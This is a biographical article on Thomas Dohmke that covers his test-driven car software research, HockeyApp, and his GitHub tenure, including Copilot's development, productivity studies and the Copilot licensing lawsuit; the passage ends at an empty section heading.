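# Thomas Dohmke: a professional biography, from HockeyApp to GitHub and Entire

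## Education and early work on car safety software, 1998 to 2010

Thomas Dohmke (born 1978) is a German and American software engineer and executive who ran GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, from November 2021 to 2025. He started as a freelance programmer in Berlin in 1998, worked for the carmaker DaimlerChrysler from 2002 to 2006 and for the engineering company Bosch in 2007 and 2008, and finished a doctorate at the University of Glasgow in 2008. He then co-founded HockeyApp, a service for developers of mobile apps, which Microsoft bought in 2014. He joined Microsoft in 2015 and GitHub in 2018. In August 2025 he announced he would leave to found another company. In October 2026 that company, Entire, opened a rival to GitHub built for coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands themselves. Dohmke has also sat on the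 supervisory board of the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom since April 2026.

HockeyApp, GitHub and Entire all make developer tools, software that programmers use to write, test, ship or repair other software. Much of this work relies on Git, the most widely used system for recording successive versions of source code. A repository is a project's files and their recorded history. A commit is one recorded change to a repository. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, which others can review first. A code hosting platform, such as GitHub, stores repositories and lets people review and merge changes.

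Dohmke's first developer tool came earlier than any of these companies, and its users were engineers who design control systems for cars.

### Berlin, Stuttgart and Glasgow

*Dr. Thomas Dohmke*, Deutsche Telekom's profile of its board member, lists the dates of his early career. Dohmke freelanced in Berlin as ToDoSoft from 1998 to 2002. In 2002 he joined DaimlerChrysler in Stuttgart as a systems engineer, and a year into the job he completed his first degree, a Diplom in technical computer science at the Technical University of Berlin. He worked as a project manager at Bosch, also in Stuttgart, in 2007 and 2008.

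Dohmke's Glasgow doctorate is in mechanical engineering, but his thesis is about a way of writing software, with a car safety system as the test case. He must have done at least part of the work while employed in industry, because an article he published on the same subject in 2007, while he worked at Bosch, lists Glasgow's mechanical engineering department as its address.

### Writing the test first

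In test-driven development, programmers write an automated test first, watch it fail, and only then write the code that makes it pass. Most programmers test their software after writing it. *Test-Driven Development* (2005), an overview in an IEEE Computer Society magazine, traces the practice back several decades in various forms and links its growing popularity to extreme programming, a method in which teams work in very short rounds with little design up front.

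Adler (2020) describes the cycle in *Study on the Efficiency of Test-Driven Development for Automotive Systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The developer first turns a requirement into a test, which involves some design decisions because the test must specify the new component's inputs and expected outputs. The test fails because the code it needs doesn't exist yet. The developer then writes enough code to pass the test, cleans up the code, and reruns the test to check that the cleanup broke nothing, before moving on to the next test. Dohmke's own definition centres on the same two rules, that developers write new code only after an automated test has failed and that they eliminate duplication.

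By the mid-2000s programmers had applied this mainly to ordinary business software. Dohmke's example is a payroll application, which is an easy case because a function takes in hours and a wage and returns one number that anyone can work out beforehand. The correct output is harder to work out beforehand for software that controls a car's brakes, because the output changes from moment to moment and affects the car's speed, which then becomes a new input.

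Car engineers often draw such software in Simulink, a graphical language from MathWorks, instead of writing it as text. Blocks, which can contain other blocks, stand for functions, and the lines between them carry signals. A generator then turns the drawing into code for the car's computer. Simulink also lacked a framework for running tests automatically, which test-driven development needs because it involves running tests constantly. Programmers had written such frameworks for nearly every programming language, and Dohmke built one for Simulink.

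### How the Simulink framework worked

*Automated Testing of Graphical Models in Heterogeneous Test Environments*, a paper by Beresnev, Rumpe and Schroven for a March 2009 workshop in Hamburg, gives the best account of the framework by anyone other than its author. It calls the framework slUnit and cites Dohmke's 2007 article as the source. Schroven worked on driver assistance at Volkswagen, so within two years the tool had reached engineers at a competitor of Dohmke's former employer.

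Dohmke wrote slUnit in Simulink's language, so nobody has to learn a second language to write tests. Beresnev and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons automated tests of this type caught on among programmers. An engineer opens a template with an empty test case, a placeholder for the component under test, buttons to start the tests and a progress bar. Each test case feeds an input signal into the component and contains the output the engineer expects. A block called an assertion compares the actual and expected outputs.

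The component's behaviour unfolds over time, so each test simulates the model for a certain period and fails if even one value is wrong at any time step. If a test crashes, slUnit stops it and runs the next one. A shared block handles work that every test case needs, such as converting the input into the right units. At the end, each test case turns green or red on the screen.

The design suited a single engineer better than a department. Someone had to have the model open to run the tests, and the results stayed in the model as coloured blocks, so a project with tests in many files had no overview of the results. Beresnev and colleagues added a program that ran all the test files unattended and wrote the results to a web page, with links from the summary to each test. They also generated small adapters that made slUnit tests look like tests for C++, a conventional programming language, because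 car projects usually mix the two. A red block still showed only that a test had failed, not how the signals had behaved before the failure, a weakness they left for later.

### A controller built from its tests

Dohmke wrote the 2007 article, *Test-Driven Development of a PID Controller*, with Henrik Gollee, a control engineer in the same Glasgow department. It appeared in a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Software* on test-driven development. In a Microsoft blog post, *IEEE Software Special Issue on Test-Driven Development*, one of the issue's editors wrote that the two editors had looked for non-trivial uses of the method, and listed control systems design first.

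A PID controller is about as standard a piece of control engineering as exists. *PID Without a PhD*, an introduction for programmers, notes that engineers have used it for over a century, in mechanical and pneumatic versions before electronic ones. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller measures the error e, the gap between the value someone wants and the value the system has, and computes its command from three terms:

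command = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (how fast e is changing)

The three constants, called gains, set how strongly each term acts. Choosing them is the designer's job.

A small example, not taken from Dohmke and Gollee, shows how tests can drive that choice. The process and the first gain come from *Tuning a PID Compensator*, a set of teaching notes, and the speeds are there to make the numbers easier to picture. Suppose a controller has to bring a vehicle to 100 km/h, and the vehicle responds like the process in the notes, which engineers write as 1/(5s² + 6s + 1).

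The first requirement is that the speed should settle within 5 per cent of the target. The engineer writes a test for this and runs it with the proportional gain, Kp, at 1 and the other two gains at zero. For this process, the error after settling is 1/(1 + Kp), or one half, so the vehicle settles at 50 km/h and the test fails. Raising Kp to 19 reduces the error to 1/20, or exactly 5 per cent, and the test passes.

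The next requirement is that the speed never rise more than 10 per cent above the target. The new test fails because a gain of 19 makes the vehicle respond quickly but overshoot, with a calculated peak of about 130 km/h before the speed falls back to 95. So the engineer adds the derivative term, which resists rapid change. With Kd at 8, the peak drops to about 103 km/h. The derivative term vanishes once the speed stops changing, so the final error is still 5 per cent and the first test still passes.

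If somebody later asks for exactly 100 km/h, the engineer writes a third test and adds the integral term, which keeps growing as long as any error remains. If the integral gain is too large, the speed will swing again and the second test will fail. After many such changes, an engineer tuning a brake by eye could miss a problem like this.

That last step is close to Dohmke and Gollee's argument for the method. After building the Simulink model, car engineers already run the generated code against a simulated vehicle (software-in-the-loop), then run the real control computer against a simulated vehicle (hardware-in-the-loop), and finally drive the car. Each stage turns up surprises that send them back to the model. In the test-driven version, they first write a new test for each surprise, using either a changed vehicle model or signals recorded during the trial, and keep all the older tests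 to protect the controller's basic behaviour. Keeping the existing sequence of checks probably made the proposal easier to sell to a carmaker.

### The collision prevention system

In the thesis Dohmke applied the method to a system much larger than a single controller, designed to prevent a car from running into the vehicle in front. Bevan (2008), in *Development of a vehicle dynamics controller for obstacle avoidance*, another Glasgow thesis from the same year, observes that systems to warn drivers and help them stop in an emergency were just starting to appear on production cars. Bevan, whom Gollee supervised, worked on the longer-term problem of steering around an obstacle.

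Dohmke derived an architecture of four software components from the system's requirements. Each component represents a different kind of problem in control software: logical combinations, mathematical algorithms, experimental problems and control theory. For each, he worked out a systematic way to turn the requirements into test cases, since a single procedure would probably not have worked for all four. The thesis abstract names the four kinds of problem but does not describe the procedures.

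Logic is the easiest to test. Suppose the system should warn the driver when there is a vehicle ahead, the gap is closing and the driver is not braking. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and the engineer can test them all. A mathematical algorithm has too many possible inputs for that, so the engineer works out a few answers by hand to test against. For example, the time left before a collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second should give four seconds. The engineer also tests awkward cases, especially a closing speed of zero, which would require dividing by zero.

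Nobody can calculate the right answer to an experimental problem in advance. How early a warning has to come depends on how drivers react, so the expected value in the test has to be measured. The control theory component needs tests like those for the PID controller, which check the shape of a response over time against a model of the vehicle. Dohmke also designed this component's controller in two conventional ways and compared the results for stability and performance.

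He then tested the system with drivers in a simulator. The abstract reports a "significant reduction of the accident rate for rear-end collisions" with the system, but doesn't specify the number of drivers, the size of the reduction, or whether "significant" means statistically significant. Prototype vehicles were then tested on tracks and in the field for the narrower purpose of verifying that the complete system met its functional requirements.

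These trials provide evidence about the safety system but little about test-driven development, since a team that wrote its tests last might have built a system that prevented as many collisions. Evaluating the method requires comparing two ways of developing the same kind of software, and Dohmke closes the thesis by evaluating his process against traditional ones.

Adler later made such a comparison independently, building the control software for a small electric motor in Simulink and alternating between writing tests first and writing them last. Development was more efficient with the tests first. Larger modules were also simpler that way, by several measures of how their blocks connect, but smaller modules were simpler with the tests last. The results support Dohmke's case only mildly, because one person did all the work on one small system, and simpler software does not necessarily have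 fewer faults on the road.

### What became of the framework

slUnit did not last. SourceForge's *mlUnit*, the project page of a sister framework for MATLAB, the text-based language that accompanies Simulink, describes slUnit as no longer maintained. MathWorks eventually supplied tools of its own. Puvvala (2017), in *Simulink and the MATLAB Unit Testing Framework*, a post on a MathWorks blog, dates the close link between the company's Simulink Test product and its general testing framework to a release named R2016b, about nine years after the article with Gollee.

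As late as 2020, Adler found that the official product, Simulink Test, could create a test only for a block that already existed, so anyone who wanted to start with the test had to draw an empty block with inputs and outputs. Adler concluded that the test environment significantly hindered test-driven development. The slUnit template had included much the same workaround, a placeholder for the component under test, for engineers who would start with the test.

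Dohmke had left the car industry by then. After Bosch he returned to Berlin and to freelance work, developing software for MTV Networks Germany in 2009 and 2010, and then moved into iPhone programming.

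## HockeyApp and its sale to Microsoft, 2010 to 2018

In 2010, Apple allowed ordinary iPhones to install apps only from the App Store. Developers could send unfinished apps to testers through an exception called ad hoc distribution, but the apps would install only on phones the developer had registered in advance. To register a phone, the developer collected its identifier from the tester and listed it in a file called a provisioning profile.

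Testers also had work to do. *Building iOS apps for Over-The-Air AdHoc distribution* (2011), a guide on a developer's blog, lists the steps: download the app and perhaps a new profile, drag both into iTunes in the right order, and sync the phone. The guide adds that a developer would be lucky if the tester then had time to open the app.

Apple made it easier to give testers an app with iOS 4 in 2010. A developer could put the app on a website next to a small file describing it. When a tester tapped a link, the phone asked for confirmation and installed the app as if it came from the App Store. But developers still had to run the website, write a new description file for every build (one compiled version of the app) and tell their testers about each new build.

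Developers also had trouble diagnosing crashes. When an app crashed on someone else's phone, its developer got a crash report at best, and the raw report was nearly useless. According to Microsoft's *iOS Symbolication*, it shows which memory addresses the app was using when it crashed, but not the function names or line numbers a programmer needs to find the fault.

### From an uploaded build to a grouped crash report

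HockeyApp grew out of free, open-source tools for these two problems. *HockeyKit*, a copy on GitHub of the distribution tool's project page, traces the tool to a June 2010 blog post by Jeffrey Sambells on Apple's wireless installation. CocoaPods, a directory of code for Apple developers, lists Andreas Linde as the tool's author. Linde also wrote QuincyKit, which collected crash reports. The founders explained in The Register's *Microsoft shells out the pucks for analytics firm HockeyApp* (2014) that the distribution tool was first called just Hockey, a play on the "hoc" in "ad hoc" and the word "key".

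HockeyApp ran the web server that developers using HockeyKit had to provide themselves. A developer uploaded a build and chose who could have it, and testers installed it from a web page on their phones. The cheapest plan at launch cost $20 a month for five apps and 100 users, according to MacStories' *HockeyApp Brings Enhanced Beta Distribution For iOS Apps*, and testers paid nothing.

The developer also added a small HockeyApp library to the app itself. According to *HockeySDK-iOS*, the project page for the iPhone version, the library checked for a newer test build and, if it found one, showed the tester the release notes and offered to install it. This saved developers from chasing testers who were still reporting faults in an old version.

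If the app crashed, the library saved a report on the phone. When the app next started, the library asked the user to send the report, because a crashing app can't be relied on to send anything. This also worked in apps downloaded from the App Store, so a developer could keep learning about crashes after the test period.

The next step was to make the report readable, which programmers call symbolication. The tools that build an app can also produce a symbol file, which matches memory addresses to places in the source code. If a photo app's crash report points to address 4A2C, the symbol file might show that this address belongs to line 87 of the function that loads thumbnails. The next build may put the same function at a different address, so every build needs its own symbol file.

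According to Linde's *QuincyKit*, his original tool used a script on the developer's Mac to fetch new reports, symbolicate them and send them back to the server. The developer had to keep the symbol file for every version, and the script didn't check whether the right one was there, so a report could come back still unreadable. HockeyApp's customers got reports that were already symbolicated.

QuincyKit then grouped reports that probably came from the same bug and counted them, so the developer could see which bugs caused the most crashes. The developer could mark a group as fixed in a certain version, and the next user to report that crash would immediately learn that a fix was available or waiting for Apple's approval.

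HockeyApp also collected written feedback from inside the app and showed which devices and languages testers had covered. Dohmke's earlier framework for car software could find only faults that an engineer had thought to test for. Crash reports revealed some of the others, but only after a user had run into them.

### Four founders and no investors

Dohmke told HockeyApp's story in Heavybit's podcast episode *Ep. #40, Getting Acquired, Founder Conviction, DevOps in Continuous Delivery*, recorded at a Microsoft conference in 2017. The company had four founders. Two were independent developers with their own apps in the App Store, while Dohmke and a partner he calls Stefan built apps for media companies under contract.

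Kass (2014), in *Microsoft Buys HockeyApp for Mobile Development Services*, gives the full names as Thomas Dohmke, Stefan Haubold, Andreas Linde and Michael Simmons. Linde and Simmons must therefore be the two who had their own apps. The four wrote in their blog post announcing the sale that they had first made HockeyApp as a tool for their own apps, as Dohmke also said on the podcast.

Accounts give different founding dates because they refer to different events. Dohmke says the founders started in 2010, which fits the June 2010 blog post that prompted HockeyKit. The Register gives 2011, when the commercial service launched.

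Deutsche Telekom's *Information on the Supervisory Board candidates* lists Dohmke as co-founder and chief executive for Germany of two limited companies in Stuttgart, Codenauts GmbH from 2010 and Bit Stadium GmbH from 2011, both until 2015. Heavybit's short biography puts Codenauts before HockeyApp, so Codenauts was probably the contracting business and Bit Stadium the company behind the paid service.

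HockeyApp never had outside funding, according to Dohmke. Investors told him he had a "lifestyle business", a dismissive term for a company that supports its owners comfortably but won't grow enough to make investors rich. The founders thought it was a nice lifestyle. Dohmke argues that a company without investors can keep going as long as its founders enjoy the work and it earns enough to pay for salaries and servers. His example was a company that had only ever made signs for petrol stations.

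Paul Biggar, one of the hosts, pointed out that petrol station signs might not be a good market for much longer. Dohmke replied that Tesla's chargers need signs too. Biggar still had a point, because a company that lives on its revenue has less money to fall back on if its market changes, as HockeyApp's did in 2014.

The founders answered support questions themselves, and Dohmke was still handling 20 to 30 threads a day in 2017, more than two years after the sale. HockeyApp's support forum had a public mode, which he liked because customers could help each other. Satisfied customers also brought in much of the business by recommending HockeyApp at developer meetups. The people they met took it back to their employers, such as "the German telecom".

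Dohmke concludes that you can't succeed in developer tools unless you are a developer and use your own product. But he doesn't think customers can simply tell you what to build. You might add a feature because five of them asked for it, then realise a year later that it took the company in a direction you never wanted.

Keith Ballinger, a Microsoft colleague who was also on the podcast, pointed out that people hear lessons from successful founders but not from the other 999 who were just as convinced and turned out to be wrong. Co-host Edith Harbaugh added that founders who build for themselves can wrongly assume every software company works like theirs. HockeyApp was somewhat protected from that mistake because its founders included both contractors and people selling their own apps.

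### The sale to Microsoft

The founders had planned to "always stay indie", as they wrote in the post announcing the sale. A Microsoft employee with no management role first contacted them while surveying crash-reporting tools. The founders thought Microsoft wanted a demonstration so that it could use the product, which was a reasonable guess because Skype, which Microsoft owned, had been a customer since 2011.

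Microsoft and HockeyApp discussed a custom version of HockeyApp's library, then a partnership, and eventually an acquisition. Dohmke says the founders weren't looking for a buyer. The worst part for him was dealing with lawyers and tax consultants while deciding how much to tell a team that didn't yet know about the acquisition.

Microsoft and HockeyApp announced the deal on 11 December 2014 without disclosing the terms. Microsoft planned to fold HockeyApp into Application Insights, which, according to eWeek, collected data on how applications performed and how customers used them. Application Insights was mainly for server software, and Microsoft wanted to use HockeyApp's features to extend it to iPhones and Android phones so that developers could monitor an app and its server in one place.

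Apple had bought HockeyApp's main rival, TestFlight, in early 2014, according to 9to5Mac. VentureBeat reports that the purchase was of Burstly, the company that operated TestFlight. Dohmke remembers TestFlight as the only competitor when he and his partners started.

Apple, unlike HockeyApp, could change the rules for installing test apps to benefit its own service, TestFlight. MacStories' *HockeyApp Acquired by Microsoft* reported that developers using the new TestFlight could invite up to 1,000 outside testers by Apple ID, without collecting device identifiers. The reviewer had preferred HockeyApp to the old TestFlight for its speed and reliability, but most of the test apps MacStories received had already moved to Apple's version.

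That left crash data and support for other platforms as an iPhone developer's main reasons to pay for HockeyApp. Although the end of 2014 was a good time to find a large owner, the founders didn't mention pressure from Apple. They said they sold because Microsoft's resources could make the product better.

### What happened to HockeyApp

Some users worried that HockeyApp would lose support for platforms other than Microsoft's. A reader commenting on Microsoft's announcement wrote that Apple had fairly quickly dropped TestFlight's support for non-Apple platforms. In a separate post from Microsoft (2014), Brian Harry, a corporate vice president, promised that iOS and Android support would not become second class, since getting a strong product for those platforms was the main reason for the purchase.

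Microsoft kept that promise, but its plan to absorb HockeyApp into Application Insights didn't work out as announced. OnMSFT later reported that Microsoft was urging mobile developers to switch from the Application Insights library to HockeyApp's, and that crash analysis was available only in HockeyApp.

Microsoft replaced HockeyApp with a broader service, Visual Studio Mobile Center, which it previewed in November 2016 and renamed Visual Studio App Center on 15 November 2017. Microsoft's *Thanks, HockeyApp. Visual Studio App Center Will Take It From Here* (2018) told customers that they had another year to move.

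Microsoft officially retired HockeyApp on 16 November 2019. It let some apps stay longer because App Center still lacked features they needed (Microsoft, *HockeyApp is being retired*, 2019). On 1 December 2020 Microsoft ended the last support for HockeyApp's library (Microsoft, *Extended HockeyApp SDK support is being retired*, 2020). Apps that still contained the library could no longer send crash reports or offer updates to testers.

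Microsoft kept using HockeyApp's technology after the closure. According to Microsoft's *Migrating Existing Services*, App Center used HockeyApp's distribution and crash services internally. App Center itself closed on 31 March 2025, except for its analytics and crash diagnostics, which Microsoft extended until 30 June 2026, according to its *Visual Studio App Center Retirement*.

### Mobile Center and the move to Seattle

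After the sale, Dohmke moved with his family from Germany to the Seattle area, and in 2015 he started at Microsoft as a team manager. In 2016 Microsoft bought Xamarin, whose tools let developers write iPhone and Android apps in Microsoft's programming language C#. The reader who had worried that HockeyApp would end up like TestFlight had asked for this purchase in the same comment.

Nat Friedman, who had founded Xamarin with Miguel de Icaza and would run GitHub before Dohmke did, became the Microsoft vice president in charge of mobile developer tools. Ballinger, who had been Xamarin's head of product, built Mobile Center with Dohmke and their team. In its launch message on Product Hunt's *Visual Studio App Center* page, the team described itself as a combination of HockeyApp, Xamarin Test Cloud, CodePush and more. Test Cloud ran apps on real phones that Microsoft kept for testing, and CodePush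 sent updates to apps users had already installed.

Desmond (2016), in *Microsoft Announces Visual Studio 2017 RC, Visual Studio for Mac, More*, reported that at the launch Friedman called Mobile Center "mission control for mobile app development". Mobile Center started with the source code in a GitHub repository, whereas HockeyApp had started with a finished build. It could build the app, run a set of tests after each commit and send the build to testers under rules the developer chose. Developers could also run their tests on thousands of real phones.

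Dohmke told Desmond he was particularly excited about two features, Build and Tables. Build produced iPhone and Android apps in a few clicks, and he expected many customers to love not needing a Mac. Tables let an app store data on Microsoft's servers and sync it after being offline, without the developer writing server code.

Dohmke also tried to keep the direct contact with customers he had enjoyed at HockeyApp. Mobile Center had a chat window where users could reach the people building the product. He said on the podcast that Microsoft's customers usually talked to a support engineer, who then talked to the developers. Ballinger admitted, however, that some customers complained about slow replies in the chat, which happened because at certain hours nobody who knew the answer was awake, even with staff in the United States, Europe and Asia.

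By 2018 Dohmke was a principal director of program management. According to Neowin, his team at Microsoft built HockeyApp, App Center, Xamarin Test Cloud, CodePush and Azure Notification Hubs, a service for sending notifications to phones.

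## GitHub: from the acquisition to chief executive, 2018 to 2025

On 4 June 2018 Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in stock. Chris Wanstrath, GitHub's co-founder and chief executive, would move to a technical post at Microsoft, and Nat Friedman would succeed him. Friedman had run Microsoft's mobile developer tools while Dohmke was building Mobile Center. More than 28 million developers then used GitHub, according to Microsoft's announcement (2018).

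News that Microsoft was buying GitHub worried some developers. GitHub was the most popular home for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, and Microsoft had a long history of hostility to such software. Microsoft also competed with companies that kept their code on GitHub. Microsoft promised that GitHub would operate independently and that developers could go on using any language, tool or cloud service. Friedman (2018) repeated the promise in *Pull request successfully merged. Starting build…* when the deal closed on 26 October 2018.

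Bloomberg's *Microsoft Names Dohmke CEO of Code-Sharing Platform GitHub* (2021) reported that these fears had largely not come true. There had been some clashes, though. When GitHub employees protested against a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Friedman told a staff meeting that the company had to follow Microsoft's line on the matter.

### Dohmke's part in the deal and his posts at GitHub

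In his 2025 farewell post on the GitHub blog, Dohmke recalls "running the acquisition of GitHub alongside Nat Friedman". Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's cloud chief, described a narrower role in a 2021 email to employees seen by Bloomberg, crediting Dohmke with leading the process from an engineering standpoint. So Dohmke probably ran the technical side of the purchase. Microsoft's announcement of the deal doesn't mention him, but he was a few levels below the executives it quotes.

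Dohmke moved to GitHub in 2018. Some online profiles list him as chief executive from that year, but Friedman held the job from 29 October 2018 until November 2021. *GitHub CEO Steps Down From 'Ride of a Lifetime'* (Crouse, 2025) wrongly gives 2021 as the year Dohmke joined GitHub.

Before he took the top jobs at GitHub, Dohmke was vice president for strategic programs. An archived copy of GitHub's *Our leadership* page shows that he still held that post on 26 July 2021. He was then responsible for acquisitions, engineering systems and the GitHub Archive Program, which preserves open-source code for future generations.

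In a message to staff that GitHub (2021) published, Dohmke said he had managed the project that made private repositories free for all developers. He also listed three acquisitions he had handled: npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code; Dependabot, which proposes updates when a project relies on outdated code; and Semmle, which searches code for security flaws. He added that he had started programming in the late 1980s on a Robotron KC 87, an East German home computer.

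By 4 October 2021 the GitHub leadership page listed Dohmke as chief product officer, in charge of product strategy and the roadmap. He held the job for less than four months. On 3 November Friedman announced in a farewell post (GitHub, 2021) that he was leaving to advise and invest in start-ups and that Dohmke would become chief executive on 15 November. Dohmke would report to Julia Liuson, whom Microsoft had just promoted to president of its developer division. GitHub had 73 million users by then.

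### How Copilot worked at first

GitHub Copilot, the company's AI programming assistant, began under Friedman. GitHub opened a technical preview on 29 June 2021, while Dohmke was still in strategic programs. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2021), Friedman said that GitHub had been building it with the AI company OpenAI for the previous year. Dohmke's later role as product chief included Copilot, but only for the last few months before he became chief executive.

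The preview ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on a large amount of public source code. In its launch post, GitHub (2021) described Codex as much better at writing code than GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model.

Copilot worked inside the editor, the program in which developers write code. As a developer typed, Copilot sent the code before the cursor to the model, which predicted what would come next. Copilot displayed the prediction as a suggestion, which could be the rest of a line or a whole function, and the developer could accept or ignore it.

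Suppose a programmer writes a comment asking for the number of working days between two dates, followed by a function name. The model was trained on many similar functions and can probably write the rest. It has no information about whether the programmer's company counts the first day, or which public holidays apply, so the programmer still has to read and test the suggestion.

Copilot's model could take in only about 6,000 characters at a time, or 150 lines of 40 characters each (GitHub, 2023). Copilot therefore had to choose what to send the model, and GitHub's engineers gradually improved how it chose.

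The engineers first let Copilot search the other files open in the editor for passages that resembled the code around the cursor. They found that even a poor match was better than none, and programmers accepted 5 per cent more suggestions after the change. The engineers then started sending the code after the cursor as well, and acceptances rose by 10 per cent. The later code helps when somebody goes back to fill in a function that the rest of the file already uses, because it shows what the function has to return.

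Both figures are relative, so if programmers had been accepting 20 suggestions in every 100, a 10 per cent rise would bring that to 22. They are also a rough guide to usefulness, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and then spend ten minutes fixing it.

Dohmke turned the Copilot preview into a paid product on 21 June 2022. It cost $10 a month or $100 a year, and was free for verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview over the previous year. GitHub (2022) said that Copilot was writing nearly 40 per cent of the code in files where it was switched on, in popular languages such as Python.

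### From suggestions to agents

In March 2023 Dohmke announced Copilot X, a plan to extend Copilot beyond suggesting the next line of code. Its main part was a chat window with access to the programmer's code and error messages, which could be asked to explain a passage, write tests or propose a fix for a bug. According to GitHub (2023), the plan used OpenAI's newer GPT-4 model and also included voice commands, help with the command line and automatic descriptions of pull requests.

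One planned Copilot feature, close to the subject of Dohmke's doctorate, would warn developers when a pull request had too few tests and suggest more. Copilot Chat became generally available in December 2023. GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) announced the date and claimed that the company, founded on Git, was now "re-founded on Copilot".

Copilot had relied on OpenAI's models from the start. On 29 October 2024 Dohmke announced that users could also choose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at first only in chat. GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* says the company added them because different models had become good at different programming tasks. The change also made GitHub less dependent on a single supplier. Dohmke later called Copilot the first Microsoft product to offer models from several companies.

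Before agent mode, Copilot usually left the programmer to run the code and report what had gone wrong. Agent mode, which Dohmke introduced in a February 2025 post from GitHub (2025), took over much of that work. Copilot changed the files, examined the resulting errors, and tried again until it finished the task. It could also work out steps the programmer hadn't mentioned, but it still needed the programmer's approval before running commands on their computer.

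The coding agent followed on 19 May 2025. A developer can assign it an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, just as they would assign one to a colleague. According to GitHub, the agent then starts a temporary computer in the cloud, copies the repository onto it and searches the code for the relevant parts. It edits the files and saves its work as commits in a draft pull request, where the developer can follow its progress. When it has finished, it asks the developer for a review and revises the code in response to any comments on the pull request.

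GitHub let the agent write only to branches it had created, which are separate lines of work that don't affect the main version of the project. The agent could reach only approved internet addresses. In projects that required approval for changes, the developer who had assigned the task couldn't give it, so a second person had to review the result.

Dohmke wrote that the agent was best at tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code. The agent runs the tests to check its own changes, so in a project with few tests it may break something without detecting it. Dohmke had wanted car engineers to keep their old tests for much the same reason.

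The agent used GitHub Actions, a service for automatically building and testing code that GitHub had introduced in 2018. Dohmke inherited Actions and the original Copilot, while Copilot's paid release, chat, choice of models and agents all came while he was chief executive. GitHub extended the agent to every paying subscriber on 25 September 2025, some weeks after he had announced his departure (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

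In his farewell post in August 2025, Dohmke reported that GitHub had more than 150 million developers on its platform and more than 20 million Copilot users. He did not say how many of the Copilot users paid. GitHub had introduced a free version of Copilot within the previous year, so not all of the 20 million were subscribers.

### Whether Copilot made programmers faster

When GitHub advertised Copilot, it usually said that developers coded up to 55 per cent faster with it. The number comes from an experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, and the fourth was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

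They recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, in May and June 2022. They randomly chose 45 to get Copilot, and the other 50 worked without it. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right text, without handling any network traffic.

The researchers timed each participant from when they received the task template until their code first passed all 12 tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Participants without Copilot could still search the web and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

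Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes the others took. They worked at more than twice the speed, so GitHub's slogan understated the result. But the sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21 to 89 per cent. The four people who needed more than 300 minutes all worked without Copilot, though the result held when Peng and colleagues left them out.

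The larger problem is that the task, writing a web server, is a standard exercise that appears many times in the public code used to train such models. The participants also started with almost no existing code to understand, whereas most professional work consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not apply to such projects, and they didn't measure the quality of the code.

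Later studies of broader groups all found smaller gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, which covered three organisations, found a gain about half the size of GitHub's. As in the GitHub experiment, less experienced developers gained the most.

The research organisation METR, which is independent of GitHub, got the opposite result with experienced open-source developers. Between February and June 2025, they took about 20 per cent longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. They were working on their own repositories, according to the abstract quoted in Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They knew the code well, so they needed less help than a freelancer with an unfamiliar exercise. METR tested AI tools in general, so the slowdown doesn't measure Copilot's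 effect.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable because many developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI. According to METR (2026), their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small, since the developers who stay away are likely to be those who gain the most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

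By then the tools were very different from the one GitHub tested in 2022. The 55 per cent figure is for a program that completed code as a person typed, so it can't be used to judge an agent that works alone and sends back a pull request.

### The lawsuit over public code

In November 2022 several anonymous programmers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. The complaint concerned the public code that OpenAI had used to train Codex. Open-source licences allow anyone to reuse code, but usually require copies to keep the author's name and the licence text. The programmers argued that Copilot could reproduce their code without either.

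GitHub replied that it had been committed to developing Copilot responsibly from the start. In January 2023, GitHub and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot had harmed them and that Copilot took nothing away from the open-source code available to the public. GitHub also offered a setting that blocked suggestions matching public code.

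In 2024 the judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim that Copilot had illegally removed copyright information. He held that the claim required an identical copy of someone's work, which the programmers hadn't shown. He let them continue with the claim that GitHub had broken the terms of their licences. The programmers took the question of identical copies to a federal appeals court, and Tigar put the rest of the case on hold. When Dohmke announced in August 2025 that he would leave, the appeal was still pending and neither court had decided whether training on public code was lawful.

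### Open source and the EU AI Act

Dohmke also spoke for open-source developers in the debate over the European Union's AI Act. OpenForum Europe's *Thomas Dohmke* lists him as a speaker at its 2023 summit, where he argued that the law should exempt them and put its duties on companies that sell AI products. He pointed out that many open-source developers are volunteers and have no compliance department. The objection is that a dangerous model can do the same damage whether its maker sells it or gives it away. Large companies publish open models too, and firms that build on those models may need information that only the maker has. Dohmke got part of what he wanted in the final law of 2024, which exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall under its rules on banned practices, high-risk uses or transparency. Makers of open general-purpose models don't have to supply the usual technical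 documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the law calls systemic risk.

### More programmers with larger ambitions

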